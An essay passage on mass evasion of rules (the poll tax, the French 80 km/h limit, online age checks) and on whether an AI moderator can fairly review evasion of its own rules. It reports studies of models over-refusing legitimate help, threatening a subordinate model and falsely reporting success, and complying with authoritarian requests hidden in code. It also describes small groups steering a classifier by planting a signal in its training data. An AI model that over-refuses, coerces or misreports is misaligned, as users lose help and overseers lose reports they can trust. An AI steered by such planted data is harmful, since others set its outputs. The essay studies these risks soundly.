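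Evasion may also affect the numbers in the equation. Pasin, Szekely and Squazzoni (2026), in *An Experimental Study on Institutions and Social Norms of Tax Compliance*, tested this kind of feedback in two Italian studies, the first with 1,218 people. They propose that good institutions encourage people to pay partly through social norms, which could create virtuous or vicious circles. If so, q depends on e, as in Granovetter's model of crowds, and the operators may find a high q in the year of a scandal and a low q two years later, even though r hasn't changed.

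A last difficulty is that people's sense of fairness may follow their interests. In research that UCLA Anderson Review describes, participants divided an $8,000 property tax bill between two households, and nearly 60 per cent said the one with children at school should pay more. If people think a tax should match what the payer gets back, someone whose children have left school may sincerely come to think her bill is unfair, just when she has more to gain by not paying it. Conversely, a forum member who can get a good answer from the pharmacist every evening may stop thinking the ban is wrong, so the substitute would reduce r as well as q. The operators would then underestimate how many members had rejected the ban before the pharmacist arrived.

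## What happened when authorities faced mass evasion

Governments rarely test evaders' motives before they respond to mass evasion. Britain prosecuted people who didn't pay the poll tax and then abolished the tax. France kept an unpopular speed limit for eighteen months, then let local councils relax it. Britain and Australia are now tightening their online age checks. In each case, officials acted without knowing how many evaders rejected the rule.

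### Britain's poll tax

Margaret Thatcher's government introduced the community charge, widely known as the poll tax, in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in 1990. It replaced a local tax on property. Each council set a single amount that almost every adult owed, although students and people on the lowest incomes paid only a fifth. Two adults in a mansion owed the same as two adults in a small flat. Ministers hoped that making everyone pay would give everyone a reason to vote for a council that spent less.

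*The Anti‐Poll Tax Non‐Payment Campaign and Liberal Concepts of Political Obligation* (2014) reports that nearly a quarter of the people registered for the poll tax in England and Wales received a summons for non-payment in 1990–91, and that the Scottish authorities pursued about 38 per cent. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1992), the record of debates in Parliament, gives a total of about 11 million summonses in England and Wales by the end of 1991. Some people received one for each year they had not paid.

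A summons is a poor measure of evasion, though. Many campaigners openly refused to pay rather than evading the tax, and one member of Parliament, Terry Fields, went to prison for it. Other people tried to stay off the poll tax register, and some also stayed off the electoral register because they thought councils would use it to find them. Those who succeeded never received a summons, and those missing from the electoral register couldn't vote against the tax either. The campaign's slogan, "Can't pay, won't pay", also combined people who rejected the tax with people who had no money to pay it. Someone who accepts a tax but can't afford it is neither rejecting it nor giving in to temptation.

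The government's first response was to take people to court. Between April 1990 and September 1991, according to Hansard (1991), magistrates in England and Wales made 5.7 million liability orders, which let councils recover the debt, for example by deducting it from wages. They also issued 2,788 warrants committing non-payers to prison, or about one for every 2,000 orders. All this took 23,456 hours of court time. A machine that took the money straight from people's wages would have needed far fewer hearings, leaving protesters with fewer chances to pack the courtrooms.

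In March 1991, four months after Thatcher resigned, ministers raised the national sales tax to cut poll tax bills by £140 a head and announced that they would replace the poll tax. The council tax, which depends mainly on the value of a home, took effect in April 1993. Non-payment was only one reason for the retreat, along with a serious riot in London and Conservative MPs' fear of losing their seats.

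Suppression had worked better than one would guess from the number of summonses. By the end of March 1992, English councils had collected 97 per cent of the income they had budgeted for in 1990–91 and 89 per cent for 1991–92, according to a later answer in Hansard (1992). These figures may overstate how much of the tax owed was collected, because councils had budgeted for some non-collection. Still, the government could probably have kept the tax if its only purpose had been to raise money. Its other purpose, making voters feel the cost of their own council, suffered more because the rise in sales tax moved much of that cost to taxpayers nationally.

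Non-payment continued after the poll tax was abolished. In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, Besley, Jensen and Persson compared councils where evasion had been high under the poll tax with councils where it had been low. Both groups had similar levels and trends of evasion before the tax. After abolition, evasion fell more slowly in the councils where it had been high. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including differences in councils' capacity to collect tax and changes in enforcement.

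Their explanation depends on reputation. VoxEU's *Norms of tax compliance*, a summary of the research, describes the theory as extending a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. In a street where everyone pays, a household that doesn't pay looks dishonest. If half the street has stopped paying, some on principle, neighbours can infer much less about a non-payer's character. Replacing the tax removes the original grievance at once, but neighbours may take years to disapprove of non-payers as strongly as they did before.

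### France's 80 km/h limit

On 1 July 2018, France lowered the speed limit from 90 to 80 km/h on two-way roads without a central barrier. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, 55 per cent of fatal accidents happened on such roads.

Polls that year found that most people opposed the change. It was especially unpopular in the countryside, where people drove long distances and often saw it as a rule made by Parisians who could take the metro. In November the yellow vest movement began as a protest against fuel taxes, and people all over France burned speed cameras, smashed them or painted over the lenses. In January 2019 the interior minister said that vandals had damaged or disabled nearly 60 per cent of the fixed cameras.

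Burning a speed camera lets every passing driver evade it, whereas braking for it and speeding up again helps only the driver who does so. The vandals usually hid their faces, but everyone could see the burnt cameras. Their motives are still hard to tell, because the cameras enforced other limits besides the new one and many people saw the fines as another tax. A vandal might have been protesting against the limit, the fines, the price of diesel or President Macron.

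Even so, the average speed immediately fell by 4.3 km/h, or 5 per cent, according to Carnis (2022). An engineer who followed the 85th-percentile practice might still have recommended a higher limit.

Cerema, a public agency that advises on roads and planning, evaluated the lower limit's effect on deaths. It compared accidents before and after the change, using the rest of the French road network as a control group so that nationwide changes in traffic or weather would not count as effects of the limit (Cerema, 2020). ETSC's *336 lives saved on French roads thanks to 80 km/h limits* (2020), from a European road safety organisation, reports a 13 per cent fall in deaths relative to other roads and an estimated 336 lives saved in 18 months. The French government's *Évaluation de l'abaissement de la limitation de vitesse à 80 km/h* (2020) estimates 349 over 20 months. Journeys took an average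 of one second longer per kilometre, so a 30-kilometre drive to work took half a minute longer.

One member of parliament complained that the evaluation did not explain how it had reached its estimate of 349 lives saved, and asked for the data. In its reply, published by the Assemblée nationale, the government referred him to the accident records described in the report. The estimate assumes that deaths on these roads would have followed the trend elsewhere without the new speed limit, which nobody can check directly. The yellow vests' roadblocks might have distorted that comparison by reducing rural traffic for a few weeks. But even if the true figure were half the official one, the limit would have saved about 175 people.

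A rule can therefore achieve its purpose even if most of the people it binds don't consent to it. One reason they don't consent may be that nobody can identify the people the rule saved. A driver who would have died at 88 km/h gets home and complains about the limit because she notices only the extra half a minute.

The lives saved don't settle whether the national government was the right authority to set the limit, and it eventually compromised on that question. A law of December 2019 let the départements, France's roughly one hundred county-like authorities, restore 90 km/h on roads they managed, after studying the accident record and consulting a safety commission. Carnis found that, of the départements that changed their limits, only about 10 per cent restored 90 km/h on their whole network, and most changed less than 30 per cent of it. Some local politicians may have been reluctant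 to restore the old limit because they would have to answer for the accidents.

The vandalism probably made the limit less effective. According to ETSC, Emmanuel Barbe, France's outgoing road safety chief, said more people would have survived if the cameras had kept working. But speeds and deaths fell in the months when many cameras were out of action, so drivers' compliance can't have depended entirely on the cameras.

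### Age checks in Britain

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites and many other services to use "highly effective" age checks. For instance, a site may estimate a user's age from a selfie or match her face to an identity document. A VPN can make her appear to be in a country where the site doesn't check.

The first official figures suggested a brief burst of evasion. ISPreview's *Ofcom monitoring UK VPN use due to circumvention of Online Safety Act* (2025) quotes the head of Ofcom, the British regulator, as saying that daily users of VPN apps had doubled to about 1.5 million and then fallen to about 1 million by the end of September. It also criticises Ofcom for not explaining where the numbers came from. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) instead gave 2.2 million daily users, compared with 1.2 million before the age checks, and found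 no return to the old level. Ofcom had changed its data supplier, and the fall in September was an artefact of the data rather than a sign that people were coming to accept the checks.

BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the government, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 and found that about a quarter had used a VPN. That figure combines several motives, and the children could give more than one reason for using a VPN.

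| Reason for using a VPN | Share of child users |
|---|---|
| To keep online activity private | 30% |
| To reach certain websites, apps or games | 27% |
| To watch videos from other countries | 25% |
| To reach age-restricted websites, apps or games | 22% |
| No specific reason, or it is always on | 13% |

A parent had helped 22 per cent of these children set up the VPN, and 43 per cent of current users said a parent paid for it. So a child might appear in the daily total because her father had installed a VPN on the family's router.

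Adults have their own reasons for avoiding age checks. Among adults and older teenagers who regularly watch pornography online and have ways of bypassing the checks, 96 per cent told Ofcom that they had some concern about their personal data. That concern is reasonable, since a breach at a company handling age appeals for the messaging service Discord may have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users. A forty-year-old woman who uses a VPN to avoid sending her passport to a pornography site doesn't undermine the check's purpose of keeping children out, and she may strongly support it. She also isn't breaking the rule, because the duty to check falls on the site.

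Counting VPNs also misses most of the children who get past age checks. In the BMG survey, 39 per cent said they had got round at least one, most often a simple one that asked for a date of birth or a ticked box. Only 10 per cent of all the children had done it by making themselves appear to be in another country. More than half had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check or an easy one.

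Ofcom also tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14. In a month, 8 per cent visited a pornography site, but 87 per cent of the visits lasted less than 30 seconds, so many of these children probably reached an age check and left. Five of the children had also visited such sites in an earlier phase of the study, before the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub, one of the largest sites, fell from 122 to 8. But one 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub then tried 25 services. Nearly half of the pornography services that children visited had no age check.

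The checks therefore seem to work on the sites that have them, but less well across the internet as a whole. On social media, Ofcom found no change in the share of children who came across harmful content. It has told services to make their checks harder to fool and to consider repeating them. In June 2026 the government announced a ban on certain social media for under-16s. If repeated checks require people to hand over more personal data, they could both keep out more children and lead more adults to use VPNs.

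### Australia's under-16 limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, an announcement from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator.

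But a child can have several accounts and open new ones. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), a survey of children aged 10 to 15 and their parents, found that the share of children with an account had fallen only from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent after three months. More than 80 per cent of under-16s were still using social media at that point, with or without an account, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push*.

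When the survey asked children why they still had an account, the most common answer, from 50.2 per cent, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, while 18.2 per cent said that it had estimated their age wrongly. Some did take steps to get round the limit, and 37.1 per cent listed their age as 16 or over, but few used a VPN. Children who had not been checked had little reason to learn how to evade a check. The law binds the platforms and sets no penalty for children, so the remaining accounts mostly reflect how well the companies complied rather than defiance by children.

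In its March compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the Australian regulator eSafety found that some platforms let children retake the same age test until they passed. It began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In September parliament gave eSafety stronger powers to obtain evidence and raised the maximum penalty, to A$99 million according to Biometric Update and A$109.2 million according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. In October the communications minister said she expected the five platforms to face legal action.

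About 68 per cent of parents supported the limit both before it began and three months later. eSafety did not ask children whether they supported it. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, though three months may be too short to see a difference. But the share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent.

The extent of evasion in these cases can't be ranked, because each authority counted something different.

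| | Poll tax | French speed limit | Online age rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sign of evasion | Summonses for nearly a quarter of those registered in England and Wales | Damage to nearly 60% of fixed cameras | 2.2 million daily VPN users in Britain; accounts held by 42.1% of Australian 10- to 15-year-olds |
| Who was behind it | Objectors, people without the money, late payers | Opponents of the limit, the fines or the government | Children, adults worried about privacy, platforms that didn't check |
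| Official response | Prosecution, then abolition | Local power to restore 90 km/h | Pressure on companies |
| Compliance | Most budgeted income came in, but evasion lingered after 1993 | Average speeds fell | Fewer under-age accounts in Australia, and more sites with checks in Britain |
| Purpose of the rule | Largely failed | Fewer deaths | Mixed or too early to tell |

The amount of evasion would have been a poor guide to what happened to either the poll tax or the French speed limit. The British government abolished the poll tax even though councils eventually collected most of the money they had budgeted for. The French limit stayed in force on most roads after vandals had attacked more than half of the cameras.

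### Whether one bad law spreads disobedience to others

If people who think one law is unjust become more willing to break others, keeping that law does harm that its own evasion rate doesn't measure. Janice Nadler, an American legal scholar, tested this in *Flouting the Law* (2005). In one experiment, people read news stories written to make laws seem either just or unjust. They then answered a seemingly unrelated questionnaire about how likely they were to commit everyday offences, such as parking illegally or copying software. Those who had read about unjust laws said they were more willing to commit these offences.

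Another experiment used a 1997 case in which a young man knew that his friend was attacking a seven-year-old girl in a Nevada casino and did not stop him or call for help. The friend murdered her. The man who walked away faced no legal punishment, which outraged many Americans. Nadler varied what people read about what happened to this man legally, then asked them to act as jurors in an unrelated case. People who had read the unjust outcome, in which he went unpunished, were more willing to disregard the law when reaching a verdict.

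Nadler had people read something infuriating and soon afterwards asked what they would do, and it is unclear how long the effect lasts. In a later study, she and Elizabeth Mullen measured behaviour. People with strong moral convictions about abortion read about the trial of a doctor, and those whose convictions the verdict offended were more likely to keep a borrowed pen, which is real but very minor misconduct. The results fit Alam and Rai's finding about the park curfew.

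A law can also weaken the enforcement of other laws without making anyone angry. Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson show how this can happen in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), using a mathematical model in which enforcement depends partly on people reporting one another. Each person chooses a level of some behaviour, such as how much income to hide, and is then paired with someone at random. People prefer partners who behave similarly. The law sets a limit, and anyone caught exceeding it pays a fine and has to cut back to the limit.

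A law-abiding person has a reason to report a partner who is over the limit, because the partner will then have to behave more as she does. A lawbreaker keeps quiet, since she doesn't want the authorities looking at her. Suppose 80 people in 100 obey the law, and half of them would report a lawbreaker they were paired with. A lawbreaker's chance of being reported is then about 40 per cent. If the authority tightens the law so much that only 30 people still obey it, the chance falls to about 15 per cent. Breaking the law is now safer, so more people do it, which makes it safer still. People who have decided to break the law also have less reason to stay close to the limit. Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that a law far from prevailing norms can backfire, and that gradual tightening can work better because most people keep obeying the law at each step.

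A speed camera can record a speeding driver whether or not other drivers are speeding, so this argument applies less to automated enforcers. But few of them work entirely without human help. Australia's regulator criticised platforms for giving people poor ways to report under-age accounts, and a parent who helped her son lie about his age is unlikely to report his classmate. Evading one rule can also make people reluctant to report breaches of another. A forum member who disguises mentions of her own doses may not report a man selling counterfeit tablets, because a moderator who reads their conversation will also see what she has posted.

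Average speeds fell under the French limit, so it did not backfire as it can in the model. A cut of 10 km/h may have been too small a change from what drivers were used to, or the cameras and police may have mattered more than reports from other drivers.

### Whether giving way encourages more evasion

Officials who face mass evasion often worry that conceding will teach people that evasion works and lead them to try it on the next rule. A concession may instead convince people that the authority listens and make them more willing to obey it.

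Counting breaches of the relaxed rule can't show whether concession encourages evasion. When a département restored the limit of 90 km/h, a driver doing 88 stopped breaking the law without changing her speed. A researcher would have to compare how often people broke unchanged rules in places that conceded and in similar places that didn't. In France, the researcher could measure speeding on roads that kept the 80 km/h limit. If it rose in départements that had restored 90 km/h on other roads, but not in those that hadn't restored it anywhere, that would be some evidence that concession encourages evasion.

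It would not be conclusive, because drivers might have lost track of which limit applied where. An increase in drink-driving or phone use at the wheel would be harder to explain that way. The researcher would also need figures from before the concession, since the départements that gave way may already have had more defiant drivers. None of the French evaluations described here made this comparison.

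The poll tax study comes closer, because it followed evasion for years after a famous concession. But every council switched to the new tax at the same time, so nobody can compare councils that gave way with councils that held out. The slow decline of evasion in some places could mean that residents had learned that refusing to pay works, or that their neighbours had stopped disapproving of evasion. The second explanation seems more likely, because people in councils with little evasion had also seen the government retreat on television, and the first explanation gives no obvious reason why they learned less from it.

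More direct evidence comes from tax amnesties, in which a government lets people pay overdue tax without the usual penalties. In a laboratory experiment published in 1990, James Alm, Michael McKee and William Beck found that compliance fell after an amnesty, though tougher enforcement afterwards could offset this. Alm and Beck later studied Colorado's 1985 amnesty and found no lasting effect on the state's tax revenue. An amnesty forgives evaders without changing the rule, so these results may not apply to the abolition of the poll tax, which changed the rule but still let councils pursue old debts.

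Some evidence therefore suggests that forgiving evaders can encourage evasion, but apparently none clearly shows that changing an evaded rule does the same. The risk probably depends on what people think caused the change. If the forum's operators relaxed the dose ban a week after a surge in disguised posts, members might reasonably conclude that disguising posts would get rid of the next ban too. They would have less reason to think so if the operators had announced the review when they introduced the ban and based their decision on how many patients had come to harm.

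## Whether one AI can judge evasion of its own rules

If the forum announced a review of the dose ban in advance, it would still need a reviewer. The obvious candidate is the AI system that wrote the ban, because it has already read every post and could finish the review within a day at almost no cost.

Prosecutors, an ethics committee and a court all dealt with West Virginia's 1923 statute, and their disagreement showed that it had fallen into disuse. In the forum, by contrast, one system writes the ban, decides whether "half the usual amount" breaks it, deletes the post and rules on the appeal. Two human moderators might interpret that phrase differently, which would show anyone who noticed that the ban was vague. A single system can interpret it the same way every time, so a mistake is harder to notice because the rulings are consistent.

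Morse (2019), in *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, describes what happens when one program makes legal decisions for many people. Suppose the timekeeping software that many American employers use leaves out breaks during which hourly workers kept working. If this mistake cost 10 million workers about $1,000 each a year, they would be underpaid by a total of $10 billion a year. Morse imagines the government holding the software's maker liable for the whole sum. That could correct the error for everyone at once, but she warns that individual claims might matter less and that the law might shift in the government's favour. The forum has even less protection against such a shift, because the system that makes the rules also runs the software.

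### Members who can neither leave nor object

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain (voice). Managers can learn from either that something is wrong. But exit can weaken voice. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries had taken much of their traffic. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the state covered the railways' losses.

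A forum member can leave if another forum has different rules. If every patient forum uses the same moderation system, she will meet the same ban everywhere. She can complain, unless the system deletes complaints that mention a dose. When she can neither escape the ban nor complain about it, evasion may be one of the few signals left. Evasion resembles exit because she abandons the rule without explaining herself, though she stays on the forum. It may also weaken voice, as the lorries did, since a member who gets her answer through shorthand has less reason to argue.

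When people can neither leave nor object, their obedience tells an observer very little. Mei and Broyde (2025) make this point in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* about companies that adopt European data rules worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford sees this adoption as validating the European Union's regulatory agenda. Mei and Broyde reply that the companies are avoiding fines, which for Meta had already passed €2.5 billion under the main European privacy law.

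They want the people under algorithmic rule to authorise it through representative bodies that can consent, contest or refuse, and individuals to keep a right to resist. Their argument concerns public power under the American constitution, so it doesn't directly bind a private forum. Somebody also has to decide when a right to resist applies. If the moderation system decides whether a member's evasion counts as lawful resistance, the right doesn't protect her.

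### A judge with the same blind spots

Locke thought people should not judge their own cases because self-love makes them partial. An AI system may have no self-love, and it has no salary or reputation to protect. That might make it a fairer judge of its own rule than a human official would be.

But partiality is only one reason to want a second judge. Suppose the system estimates that one dose report in 500 puts somebody in hospital, when the true figure is one in 5,000. It wrote the ban because of that estimate and will use it again to interpret the evaders' posts. Even an honest review will therefore repeat the original mistake, and so would a review by a second copy of the system. Language models may also be partial in a sense. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models acting as judges tend to prefer text they produced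 themselves.

The operators can also give the system a stake unintentionally. If they judge it by how many disguised doses get through, it can improve its score by rewriting the ban or by improving the filter. Improving the filter is easier, because the system could train overnight on the shorthand used by the 600 evaders it has caught, whereas rewriting the ban well would require evidence about harm that it doesn't have. The system would then use what it learns from evasion only to improve enforcement.

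A platform can shape its evidence without deleting anything. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) mathematically models a platform that chooses which users see one another, in a way the users can't observe. In the model, collective action rises when people see more users who are inclined to act and falls when they see more who aren't. The forum's system could have a similar effect unintentionally. If it promoted calm discussions, members who disliked the ban might conclude that they were alone.

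Some researchers have already had language models make rules, judge cases and impose punishments, though only in simulations. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated people can bring lawsuits. At set intervals, a legislative module driven by a language model collects these cases, especially those that no existing law covers, and considers whether to add, change or remove a law. Lawsuits are a better source for this than a log of evasion because each includes a grievance, but they don't capture breaches that people successfully hide.

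The forum's system is therefore well placed to gather and sort evidence about the ban, but it is a poor judge of whether that evidence counts against the ban.

### What language models do when a rule is indefensible

How well language models recognise a bad rule is partly an empirical question. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports the largest test so far, which used 1,290 invented requests for help breaking a rule. In 209 control cases, the rule was sound and a good adviser should decline. In the others, something weakened the case for obeying the rule.

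| What undermines the rule | Illustration |
|---|---|
| The authority has no right to make it | A shopkeeper wants to evade a military junta's curfew |
| Its content is indefensible | A town makes residents sort recycling into five categories, then sends it all to one landfill |
| Officials apply it unfairly | A pedestrian gets a sudden ticket under a jaywalking law that nobody has enforced for decades |
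| The person has good reason for an exception | A traveller climbs through a friend's window to fetch the passport he left there |

The rule-makers ranged from national governments to landlords and sports clubs, and 130 of the cases involved digital platforms or content moderation. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote the requests. Automated checks rejected any case where a politically moderate reader could plausibly defend the rule, or where the evasion itself involved something like forgery. The researchers then put the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and GPT-5.4 classified the answers without being told which model wrote them.

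The models gave usable help in 24.6 per cent of the cases with a defective rule, compared with 4.2 per cent of the controls. They distinguished bad rules from good ones to some extent, but refused about three-quarters of the requests that the researchers thought deserved help. In 57.5 per cent of the cases with a defective rule, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, but it often declined anyway.

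The models failed in different ways. Five configurations of GPT-5.4 helped with only 7.7 to 10.8 per cent of the defective-rule cases, and letting the model reason at length did not improve this. Grok-4 helped with 58.0 per cent of those cases, but also with 33.5 per cent of the controls. That gap is slightly wider than the average, but Grok-4 is still a poor judge of rules because it helped with evasion in a third of the cases where the rule was sound.

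Many requests also called for dual-use information, which could be dangerous whatever the merits of the rule, such as how to defeat a security system. An automated check flagged 57.4 per cent of the defective-rule cases for this reason. The models still refused 59.6 per cent of the rest. By implication, they helped with about 40 per cent of the unflagged requests and roughly 13 per cent of the flagged ones. Dual use therefore explains much of the refusal, but far from all. Pattison and colleagues add that the check may have flagged too much, which would leave mostly low-stakes cases in the unflagged group.

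Two human reviewers checked 200 of GPT-5.4's classifications. They agreed closely with it about whether a model had helped, but thought it gave models too much credit for discussing the rule's defects. The 57.5 per cent figure is therefore probably too high, and the gap between recognising a defect and acting on it is probably somewhat narrower than it looks.

The categories also have a weakness. One definition under justified exceptions gives the example of a driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work, and a model would be right to refuse to help him. The automated checks may have removed such cases, but any that remained would make the models look worse at recognizing justified exceptions than they are. The models also had only the user's side of the story, which in real life may be false.

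*Blind Refusal* tests models as advisers, not as enforcers. None of them had written the rule or could punish anyone for breaking it. Every injustice in the study was also meant to be obvious, while the dose ban's faults are not. The study shows at most that an AI moderator might notice a defect in its rule and still enforce it. Models that declined to help often suggested official channels instead, but on the forum an appeal through those channels goes back to the moderator.

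No independent replication seems to have appeared. The project page by Pattison and colleagues lists the paper as forthcoming at a 2026 conference and gives no results for newer models. In April, *Blind Refusal*, in the newsletter Philosophy of Computing, announced a follow-up about people trying to evade authoritarian measures. It reported that models had again deferred too readily, but gave no figures.

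Other tests come closer to enforcement. In Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andy Hall asked models to carry out authoritarian requests. Some refused when he asked directly, but all complied when he hid the request in code. Free Systems later reported that Anthropic was using the test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it. Training on a test can raise the score without changing much else, and Hall wants new scenarios that developers don't see in advance.

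*Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes a test in which models were put in charge of another model that refused a task. Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor falsely reported that it had succeeded. All the others made threats, and Grok and Gemini also falsely reported success. The non-Anthropic models made more threats when they were called managers, but the label also made models more likely to suspect a test, so they might behave differently in real use. An enforcer that misreports results would be especially hard to review, since reviewers would depend on its log.

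There is also a case for models that defer to law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) holds that AI systems should recognise and refuse unlawful requests. It cites an experiment that gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit breaches of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts. Few people would want a model to reconsider each time whether civilians deserve protection. This supports fixing some rules firmly, but it gives a moderator no reason to treat every rule it has written that way.

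### Breaking a rule in order to change it

If the operators announce that the system will relax any rule that enough members evade, evasion becomes more like a vote, and someone with ten accounts gets ten votes. Groups will organise to break rules they want removed, and some of the people who take part would never otherwise have broken them.

Where a system learns from its users' data, a very small group may be enough. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, imagine a company that trains a classifier on data from its users. A share α of the users agree to mark their data with an unusual signal and attach a label of their choice. They succeed when the trained classifier gives that label to anything carrying the signal. If the company's classifier is optimal for the data it receives, then

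> success rate ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) / α

Here ξ is how often the signal occurs in ordinary data, and Δ measures how strongly ordinary data with the signal favour some other label. Suppose half a per cent of users take part, Δ is 0.5, and the signal occurs in one ordinary item in 10,000. The success rate is then at least 99 per cent. If it occurs in one item in 500, the guarantee falls to about 80 per cent. (For classifiers that are less than optimal the formula needs another term, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in 2024.)

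They tested the idea on nearly 30,000 résumés from a site for freelancers, where a language model had to tag each résumé with up to ten computing skills. Across more than 2,000 training runs, a group that could alter both text and labels controlled the result with less than half a per cent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. A group that could alter only the text needed about 10 per cent of the résumés that had the target skill. It could then reliably get the skill onto the model's list, but not to the top of it.

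If the system learned which posts were harmless from members' own ratings, a company selling supplements might need only 45 accounts, half a per cent of the forum's members, to get its advertisements through. The résumé experiment suggests not letting posters label the posts. If outside pharmacists decided which posts were harmful, the company could change only its wording, and it would need many more accounts. But nobody ran the experiment on a rule-making system, and a real company might notice the pattern and respond.

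Hardt and colleagues also explain why such groups may never form. Each member gives up c to take part, while outsiders get a share γ of the benefit without joining. Joining is worthwhile only if the group's success exceeds c / (1 − γ). If c is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, success must exceed 0.2. When a rule changes for everybody, outsiders get the whole benefit, so γ is 1 and no level of success makes joining worthwhile. Patients who want the dose ban lifted therefore have little selfish reason to organise, whereas the supplement company can keep its profits to itself. If evasion changes rules, the best-organised evaders may be the people whose interests the rules should serve least.

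Later work complicates this. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) finds that a group's absolute size matters as well as its share, so larger platforms may be more vulnerable. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) considers groups with different aims acting on the same system. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the mathematics to any number of groups. Groups reinforce one another when their data point to the same label and interfere with one another when their data point to different labels. So the supplement company might succeed with fewer accounts if patients were already using similar wording for their own reasons. The company running the system also has some defense, since the same article cites research showing that privacy-protecting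 training can impede these campaigns.

Coordination can be legitimate. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions gig workers who coordinate to improve their conditions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a strategy in which music fans coordinate their playlists to make underrepresented artists more visible, with little effect on other users' recommendations. Forum members who agree to post their doses on the same day, under their own names, are much closer to protesting than someone who posts alone in shorthand. But their posts are a worse sample of opinion, because the organisers decided how many there would be.

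The system therefore has to accept correction without yielding to everyone who pressures it. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) suggests that this combination is uncommon. Seven of the 12 language models it tested did what users told them, which made them as easy to exploit as to stop. Only two accepted correction without being exploitable.

### Checks that the system does not control

The forum might appoint an outside panel of two pharmacists, two long-standing members and a newly diagnosed patient to review the evidence, and let them inspect a random sample of all posts, including those the filter passed. The panel would also need its own survey, because if it saw only the system's log, it would miss whatever the log leaves out.

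Outsiders can find patterns that no single user would notice. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* warns that models may carry governments' restrictions on criticism into other products. According to Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*, a repost of an Associated Press report, the study covered ten commercial models and found them more than twice as likely to refuse critical material about restrictive leaders or governments. But the Board's study could only publicise the problem. If Mei and Broyde are right that representative bodies should be able to refuse, the forum's panel needs the power to block a rule as well as criticise it.

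Members also need a safe way to object to a rule. Objections should go to the people on the panel, with the member's name hidden from the system, and should be exempt from the filter so that members can quote the posts they are arguing about. Supporters of the ban should be able to use the channel too, or the panel will hear mostly from people with suspensions. Limiting each verified member to one objection per rule would make the channel harder to flood than an evasion count. A fixed number of objections, perhaps 200, could oblige the panel to open a review. That obligation matters because, as *Blind Refusal* shows, a model can discuss an objection intelligently and then change nothing.

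No amount of evasion should count against some rules. The forum's rule against selling tablets protects buyers, and a thousand sellers breaking it would be no reason to relax it, much as white resistance was no reason to keep schools segregated. Evasion of a protected rule can still show that the filter is failing. A list of protected rules is dangerous if the wrong party writes it. A system that classed the dose ban as life-saving would include it, and a government could add rules that protect only itself. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) cites both Chinese controls on AI output and pressure from the Trump administration on American companies to modify their models. People outside the system should therefore decide what goes on the list, publish their reasons, and name whom each rule protects. The case for the dose ban is doubtful enough that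 the ban should stay off the list until somebody has asked new patients.

Expiry dates work only if the system can't renew its own rules. Under a one-year limit, the operators would have to find evidence for the dose ban every year or let it lapse. This helps remove rules that nobody remembers the reason for. It also gives organised groups a date to plan around, and a rule could lapse because the only volunteer who understood it was away. Protected rules could have a review date without automatic expiry, so they would stay in force if nobody reviewed them.

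The remaining safeguard is to require people to ratify each change before it takes effect. This fails if the system proposes 40 changes a week, because people will soon approve them without reading them. A panel that never rejects any proposals probably isn't reading them, whereas the Modesto officer's rejections showed that he was looking at the red-light photographs. The forum could cap proposals at three a month and require each to include the best argument against it, written by someone other than the system.

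Ratification should also cover major changes to the filter. If only changes in wording need approval, the system can tighten every rule without approval by changing the filter.

### Enforcing the dose ban during a review

The forum needs a policy while these checks are under way. Suspending the ban as soon as a review opens would be a mistake, because any group that could trigger a review could then suspend any rule it disliked. A new patient who copies a dose may also suffer harm that can't be undone, whereas the system can restore a deleted post in seconds.

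Full enforcement during the review can also harm members. Someone may need the deleted information that night, and a ten-day suspension for a harmless report can't be undone. The system could therefore go on deleting all posts that state a dose, but suspend members only for advising others. A pharmacist could answer anyone whose question the system deleted. The operators would freeze the filter, except to catch people who sell tablets, so that the system couldn't end the dispute by learning the shorthand.

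If members were no longer suspended for reporting their own dose, more of them would probably report it, including some who support the ban. The panel shouldn't take the increase as a sign of growing opposition. It would be better to look for patients who were harmed by copying a dose or by going without an answer, and to hold a secret ballot on the ban. The panel should say how much harm would persuade it to keep the ban before it knows what the figures show.

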